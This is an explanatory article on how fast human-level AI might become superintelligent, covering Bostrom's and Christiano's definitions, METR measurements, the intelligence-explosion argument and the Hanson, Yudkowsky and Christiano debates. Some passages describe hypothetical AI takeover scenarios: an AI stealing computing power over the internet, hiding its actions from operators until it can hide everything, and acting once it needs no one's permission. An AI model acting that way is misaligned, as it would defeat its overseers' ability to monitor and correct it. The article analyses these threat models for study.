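# Hard versus soft take-off: how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence

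## What do "hard" and "soft" take-off mean?

Take-off is the passage from AI that roughly matches human intellectual ability to AI that far exceeds it. A hard take-off would last from minutes to months, and a soft one years or decades. The glossary of LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the debate, divides the two at about the same point. Many writers say "fast" and "slow" instead of "hard" and "soft".

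The speed of take-off matters because institutions need time to make decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that societies would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings much faster than their institutions normally can, with little room for trial and error. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, traces much of the disagreement about AI risk to the speed of take-off. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead became a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, but not if AI only made research modestly faster. Some acceleration is already visible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a November 2026 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the models of the AI company Anthropic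 had been improving on a combined test index about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

### The start, the finish and the loop

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly what capable people can do across the range of intellectual work. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, though these terms differ slightly in meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, whereas expert surveys often ask about machines that outperform people at every task. Forecasts vary widely with the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to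 deploy the machines.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the field much of its vocabulary, measured take-off up to the arrival of strong superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. Take-off measured this way lasts longer than one that ends when AI outclasses the best individual experts.

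In most accounts, AI gets from human level to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that such a loop would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. News coverage often reserves the term for an AI that designs its own successor with no human involved, but others use it more broadly. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) describes the researcher Eric Drexler's view that self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. On that broad reading, the loop began some time ago, since programmers already use AI to write the code that trains AI.

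### Two ways to time a take-off

Bostrom measured take-off by the time from the first roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence. A slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The scale suits Bostrom's concern with how people could respond. Decades would give governments time to react and engineers time to test each step, while a few days would allow little beyond carrying out existing plans. Bostrom's "fast" is narrower than the common usage of "hard", which extends to months, so a three-month take-off is moderate on Bostrom's scale and hard on LessWrong's.

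Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without that earlier four-year doubling. For comparison, an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. People can apply the test without agreeing on when a machine becomes "human-level" or "superintelligent". It measures whether weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful AI arrives.

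An invented timeline shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose world output stands at 100 when AI systems weaker than humans begin to spread through offices and factories, raising growth to 19% a year. Output reaches 201 at the end of Year 4, then grows by 40% in Year 5, to 281. On 1 December of Year 5, a laboratory completes the first human-level system, and by 6 December the system has improved itself into a superintelligence. Output then more than doubles in Year 6, to 590. The take-off was fast by Bostrom's measure, because it lasted five days, but slow by Christiano's, because the four-year doubling was complete before the first one-year doubling began. People would have had years of visible upheaval as a warning, but less than a week to respond to the last step.

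The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose human-level AI took thirty years to become superintelligent, while regulation held economic growth to 3% a year until a final year in which output doubled. This take-off would be slow by Bostrom's definition but fast by Christiano's.

Small changes in assumptions can also change the result of Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* models world output as the sum of human output and AI output, with AI output tripling every year. If human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling happens when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total rose from 1.01 to 2, a factor of 1.98. That is just short of a doubling, so the take-off counts as fast even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. If human output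 instead grows by 1% a year, the take-off counts as slow.

Even the Industrial Revolution was too slow to pass this test. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for any period in which world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many, and found two candidates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling in as little as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though records for that period are sparse.

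Other measures track AI's effects more directly. Cotra suggests counting how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year once AI can do all of their scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, software improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, this feedback loop speeds up only as machines also take over the physical work of making chips and equipment, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Barnett summarises a proposal by Tobias Baumann to track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. Barnett also uses the term "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will never reach a very high rate, perhaps 30% in a year.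 Someone who believes this could still expect computers to become superintelligent.

### Speed, jumps, dates and leads

A take-off can be very fast without containing a discontinuity, which is a single advance that delivers many years of progress at the previous rate. If scores on a test have risen two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the discontinuity is worth ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which take-off is fast but continuous. Early AI speeds up AI research a little, better AI speeds it up more, and AI close to human level does most of the research. Each stage grows out of the one before, but the last stages go by very quickly. In a discontinuous take-off, one key insight might carry AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with nothing in between. The long dispute between Christiano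 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, is mainly about which of these to expect.

Deciding what counts as a jump takes some judgement, because the answer depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Barnett points out that progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. A forecaster who projected the eighteenth-century trend would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, even though the change was gradual.

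Take-off speed is separate from the date at which human-level AI arrives, but many people hear "slow take-off" and infer that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that the opposite is somewhat more likely. In a smooth take-off, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, which brings the later milestones forward, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. Raemon therefore prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The case for changing the terms seems strong, whether or not the prediction is right.

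The speed of take-off also doesn't determine whether one project ends up far ahead of the rest. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the concentration of AI in a few hands as a separate question and groups well-known thinkers by their views on it. Yudkowsky expects a jump and a single dominant project. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but thinks the world economy could come to double every few weeks or months, with many comparable systems sharing in the growth. Growth would then be extremely fast without putting anyone in charge. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Kokotajlo as expecting no discontinuity in the technology, but still expecting one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

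### How developers build and measure AI

Arguments about take-off speed rely on a few facts about how companies make and use AI models. In training, a program feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers then train it further by rewarding success at tasks, which works best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. After training, a company can run the model, which means putting it to work, and can run many copies at the same time. Training and running a model both use compute, the processing power of computer chips.

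Research needs a share of the same chips. To learn whether a new training method helps, researchers typically train small models with and without it and compare the results. A successful experiment may raise algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a given amount of compute yields. If a new method matches the old test scores with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute for the same performance or train as if it had twice as many chips, so AI can improve even while the number of chips stays the same.

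Researchers mainly use two kinds of measurement to track how quickly models improve. One is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

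The hours in these figures are how long a person would take, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, lower than the 3 hours that Lee lists. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires, so an employee who knows the project would often be quicker.

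The longest horizons are also uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR added much longer tasks for the November 2026 update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The main result, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

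The other kind of measurement is a capability index. A single benchmark, or standard test for AI, stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. When several models have taken the same tests, their scores show how hard each test is relative to the others, and a model gets a higher index value by doing well on the harder ones. The index has no natural unit. When it rises 1.9 times as fast as before, models are gaining 1.9 times as many points per year, which doesn't mean they are becoming 1.9 times as useful.

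### Where human level begins

A single index works tolerably well for comparing models with one another but badly for comparing them with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains why: most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The paper therefore splits ability into four scales and places groups of humans on each, from average people to committees of experts.

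At the end of August 2026, the best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge. On long practical tasks such as programming projects, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. If the trend held, they would overtake the best experts in mid-2028. These placements are rough. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten statistical runs put the models below the average person on puzzles. The scientific scale also rewards breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

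METR's newer tests also show this unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the same generation of systems can finish a week of well-specified work but fail at a job that requires judging what is worth doing.

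All this makes it unclear when to start measuring a take-off. Every model since 2023 has beaten the human groups on the science scale, but the equivalent date on the puzzle scale may be 2028. That gap is longer than an entire hard take-off. Cotra notes that forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, so they also expect a longer wait between AGI and superintelligence. Two people may picture the same sequence of events and disagree about its speed only because they measure from different starting points.

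*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes another of Bostrom's landmarks, "crossover", as the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than the work of others. This landmark does not depend on a comparison with people. The guide uses Google as an example. If staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement arrives only that much sooner. The feedback would be about two hundred times as strong if a tool made everything the staff did 10% faster.

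## Why might human-level AI quickly make itself far more intelligent?

In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, I. J. Good (1966) argued that a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could start a runaway loop. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could. The better machine could then design another, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted in Gizmodo).

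Good expected the machine by 2000, according to David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 article spread the idea under the name "singularity", expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, but take-off is about how AI would get there from human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) therefore start their definition of an intelligence explosion at human-level AI.

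### Three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers bases the step from AI to AI+ on the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Emulating a brain on a computer isn't extendible beyond a certain point either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers now build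 AI by machine learning, so Chalmers's premise that AI will be produced by an extendible method looks safer than it did in 2010.

Good's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each system builds another 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th system will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no system will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but he finds proportionality plausible because small differences between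 people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing's work, for example, led to the computer, which an average person's work would not have done.

These percentages assume that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. Chalmers shows that the argument works without this assumption, as long as some ability helps in creating systems with more of the same ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Programming ability could then explode, but scientific or political skill might not rise with it. Chalmers suspects that enough other abilities would follow to make the explosion interesting.

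Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create intelligent systems. War could destroy the necessary industry, or energy could run short. People could decide not to build AI+, or governments could prevent it. An AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor. Chalmers thinks such motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

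"Soon" in this argument means within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still expect a soft take-off. Chalmers argues for a faster take-off by adding that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, which would shorten each round of design. The extreme case is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

### Bostrom's equation

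Bostrom's version is about speed from the start. *Superintelligence 6* gives the central equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it, so any gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

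The outcome then depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence takes a year to double for the first time.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Successive doublings take | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 12, 6, 3 months… | 2 years |
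| stays the same | 12, 12, 12 months… | 10 years |
| doubles | 12, 24, 48 months… | 1,023 years |

In all three rows, a machine is improving itself as hard as it can, so we can't tell from the existence of a feedback loop alone whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom's own illustration resembles the top row, except that humans keep helping. Their steady effort doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months until the system contributes as much as they do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system's intelligence grows about a thousandfold within 18 months of matching the human contribution. Bostrom doesn't present this as a forecast, but he does argue that a fast or moderate take-off is more likely than a slow one.

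Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low around human level. A single missing insight might be all that holds back an otherwise ready system. People may also overestimate the gap between a dull person and Einstein. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, that gap may be small, and an AI could cross it quickly. One objection in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* is that considerations like the second explain only how an easy problem could look hard, and give no reason to think the problem is easy. Another is that, although a late insight could have a large effect, this seldom happens on a large scale and could be said of any technology.

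Bostrom argues that optimization power should rise even before the crossover, because a promising system would attract money and researchers. The guide looks for this kind of effect in one field, renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell. Measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little sign of either change. One field chosen for convenience can't settle much, but it suggests that more effort may not bring faster progress. The guide considers the weakest part of Bostrom's argument at this stage to be the assumption that a project will either grow explosively before the crossover or already be close to it. To cross over, a project must produce more of what it needs for its own improvement than the rest of the world provides, and very few projects of any kind have come near that.

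### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the problem as one of investment. An AI uses some of its thinking to improve its own software or obtain more computers, which lets it do more thinking. The question is whether the gain from each round is large enough to keep the process going.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of rapid AI self-improvement with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because this was above 1, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce an average of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of such a process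 depends on how long each step takes as well as how much growth it produces.

If an AI gets less out of improving itself than it puts in, its self-improvement slows to a stop. If it gets slightly more out, AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of a world economy in which no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If it gets much more out, and quickly, one system could pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expects this last outcome, because an AI could rewrite its code or rent existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

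The main evidence is human evolution. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, evolution should have slowed down. Yet the move from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier move from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size is also evidence, because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth much, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save energy. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in their design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Evolution made these improvements by blind trial and error at a steady pace, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also get better at finding further improvements.

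This evidence has gaps, most of which Yudkowsky discusses. Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more and more strongly as human ancestors came to compete by wit, which would have hidden any rise in the difficulty of further gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that complex adaptations have to evolve one after another, however strong the selection, and that human brains still look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Alternatively, humans may owe their success mostly to language, which let knowledge accumulate across people and generations, a gain a species can make only once. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed every such threshold, since people still can't copy a skill directly from one head to another.

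Even if this reading of the fossils is right, it measures how much evolution gained from a given amount of selection, while the self-improvement loop depends on how much an engineer gains from a given amount of thought. Yudkowsky accepts that these two relationships are almost certainly different, and nobody has a good way to convert one into the other.

### Gains that need no self-improvement

Bostrom lists many of the large advantages a human-level AI would have over people even if it never improved its own design. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This doesn't make a computer ten million times as fast at thinking, since one thought may take many operations. A new scientist needs decades of upbringing and education, but a company can copy a trained program onto every suitable computer it has. The copies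 don't sleep, and they can exchange what they learn as data.

To take invented figures, suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers trains an AI as good as any of them and has enough chips to run 20,000 copies. Each copy works five times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40. The laboratory has gained the equivalent of 420,000 researchers, even though no copy is cleverer than the people who built it.

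How much faster research would go is less clear. Yudkowsky thinks that human science benefits remarkably little from extra scientists, and blames this mainly on human institutions and the slowness of speech. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people at chess over the internet. A team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every member. Yudkowsky admits that the example is weaker because Kasparov could read the team's online discussions. But if research is slow because each discovery has to wait for the last, 420,000 tireless researchers would also spend much of their time waiting.

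These gains could come suddenly if there is an overhang, a stock of unused compute or other resources that a new AI system could exploit at once. Bostrom describes a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of the first human-level program when it appears. There could also be an overhang of content. A program that read at machine speed with the understanding of a ten-year-old might absorb the whole Library of Congress within weeks.

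An objection in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion is that developers would already have used up these resources. A system that can read so quickly would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The objection has held up well for content, since developers now train models on enormous amounts of text long before the models match people. It is weaker for hardware, because a company that has just finished training a model can switch the same chips to running copies of it. But this gain comes only once. When every chip is busy, further progress requires more chips or better software, so the argument depends on the loop again.

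Of the advantages Bostrom lists, only the ease of editing software directly helps an AI keep improving itself. Researchers can change a program, test the result and undo the change, which nobody can do with a living brain.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing quickly through several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth often stops. For example, world population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model that extended the trend gave an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations instead projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion need unusually strong evidence.

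Thorstad's demand for a strong case is harder to meet for some claims about an intelligence explosion than for others. Accelerating growth has a precedent in the world economy, though there it was spread over millennia. An explosion that packed several years of AI progress into a few months would need far fewer doublings than one that ended with a machine thousands of times as intelligent as a person, so the larger claim needs a stronger case.

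Thorstad's best-documented objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The productivity of chip research also fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, while hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years, the trend known as Moore's law. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, and argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

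But the chip example also supports the case for rapid self-improvement. Capacity kept doubling because the industry increased its research effort enough to offset falling productivity. If ideas become harder to find, exponential growth stops only if effort fails to keep up, and in a self-improvement loop effort grows as the AI improves. Thorstad notes that many models supporting rapid self-improvement already include diminishing returns. The disagreement is therefore about whether the problems get harder faster than the ability to solve them grows.

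Bottlenecks could also limit how quickly AI improves itself. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Building chip plants and generating electricity may be among the steps that are hard to speed up. Yudkowsky replies that a sensible agent would shift its effort to whatever was holding it back, though he concedes that building new equipment takes longer than rewriting code. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, which could still be alarming, though it is far slower than the take-off over minutes or days that Bostrom describes.

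Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as transistors only about ten atoms across. These limits show that growth must end somewhere, but they are weaker evidence that it would end just above human level because, as Chalmers argues, evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence.

Finally, Thorstad argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in compute has led to roughly linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad invites those who disagree to name a plausible measure on which ability grows exponentially.

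METR's time horizon is now one such measure, having grown about 180-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This growth doesn't refute Thorstad, because developers were also using far more compute by the end of that period. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the units. Chess ratings are built so that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that the explosion argument can work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. A better test would avoid such scales by measuring how much faster an improved system completes the next piece of AI research.

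Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that the positive case is weak. Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show whether returns would hold up over dozens of rounds of improvement. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't even show that design ability follows intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that many of Bostrom's scenarios describe how AI might improve rapidly without giving evidence that it will. Others, such as the idea that one software insight could set off an explosion, merely restate the hypothesis.

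An intelligence explosion requires each gain in ability to enable the next, round after round. Whether or not this holds, a laboratory that reached human-level AI could soon have an enormous workforce of fast AI copies running on spare chips. If it doesn't hold, that workforce would produce a burst of progress and then slow down as the problems got harder. The fossil record and Alan Turing's career are weak evidence that it would continue to hold.

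## Would superhuman AI arrive in a jump or after visible intermediate steps?

If AI comes to improve itself, people might first get years of experience with systems somewhat below human level, or almost none. Much of the disagreement over which is more likely is about whether progress in AI comes from a few big insights or many small ones. In a 1998 exchange on a mailing list, Hanson argued that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. Real AI programmers need years of reading and experience, so Hanson concluded that small insights matter a great deal. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that new biological research challenged the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

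### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts that became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a joking word for a rapid rise in an AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast, local increase in capability (one inside a single project) that would take weeks or hours and leave one AI far more intelligent than anything else around.

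Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes several ways a jump could happen. One is insight. Until an AI understands the theory of AI, people have to supply the new ideas. Yudkowsky expected a jump once the AI could rewrite a standard AI textbook, because it could then direct its own development. Another is a sudden gain in resources. An AI might need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already thought of, then rent 10,000 times as much computing power, or steal it over the internet. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the work would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. An AI that had seemed stuck could start to improve rapidly without any new ideas.

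Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those on the web. If a small group with the right insights could get far ahead of the rest of the world, this one had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these accumulate from a large community of builders and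 users.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak, because a computer mouse does little to make its inventor a better inventor, whereas a better AI may well be a better designer of AI. He and Hanson largely agreed on the general conditions for one competitor to pull ahead. Hanson listed several, and Yudkowsky accepted them and added more. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help with later ones, and they shrink when competitors can copy one another or have to buy from one another. The two mostly disagreed about which of these conditions AI development would meet.

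### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress today.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly less powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He argues that this weaker AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the stronger one would. He concludes that the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal, which is the situation his economic doubling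 test is meant to detect.

Investors would help to produce visible intermediate steps. If a project could raise a large sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could transform the world, because its owner would make enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano also expects people to see human-level AI coming and invest heavily, which would leave fewer easy improvements for a small group to find.

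Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, in one of a series of conversations organised around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree little about whether slightly worse AI will come first. Yudkowsky says that people can always find some precursor if they look hard enough, but he objects to the idea that an AI with 95% of the technology would have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

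Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a jump. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI. Some situations also reward only complete success. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting. And a better technology may have no effect until it can get past a bottleneck. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval takes months. Yudkowsky therefore expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth at around 5% a year right up until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

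Yudkowsky also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value, or the digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are about which competitor captured a market, which makes them weaker evidence for a jump. Online shopping could grow gradually even if one shop ended up with most of the customers. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he says that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their crowning product, but he doubts that six profitable months of, say, superhuman translation would do much to help humanity survive what came next.

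### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress towards it. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, but they can also design nuclear power plants. He infers that a fairly small change to a mind can greatly widen the range of things it can do.

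Christiano answers that a process that steadily improves one quality can change others abruptly, because nothing keeps those other changes gradual. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, but AI developers do aim for it. If some general ability makes a system much more useful, they will try to build it in as early as possible, and the first systems to have it will be weak in other ways.

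Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it explains why evolution might have produced a jump but gives no positive reason to expect that AI development won't produce one. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small modification with huge effects, so such modifications exist.

Simple changes that turn an ape into a user of culture probably did exist, but a reply under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* seems right to separate that from the open question of whether AI developers would overlook the equivalent changes. If developers routinely test every simple change that might help, they will probably find the important one while their systems are still weak. They could miss it for longer if it showed no benefit until several other components were in place.

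The biological evidence for a single decisive change is also thin. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that research on human uniqueness attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, without clear differences in its architecture. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that comparing humans with chimpanzees only weakly suggests a threshold, since the two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to add up. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off. The example shows that a small difference in design can have a vast effect, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when engineers are looking for such differences.

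### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky also uses the nuclear chain reaction to show that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. In his example, if each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain that produces about 1,000 neutrons in all and then dies out. If the average is 1.001, the 10,000th round alone contains about 22,000 neutrons on average, and the number keeps growing. Yudkowsky notes that an hour before the first reactor reached the threshold of one new neutron per neutron, it was only slightly below it.

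But a threshold can give a good deal of warning. Suppose human researchers steadily improve AI, and each improvement helps AI find another *k* improvements, where *k* is less than 1. Each human contribution then yields a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), improvements. AI doubles the output of the human researchers at *k* = 0.5, multiplies it by ten at 0.9, and by a hundred at 0.99. Progress would therefore speed up conspicuously before *k* reached the threshold of 1, while it still depended on people.

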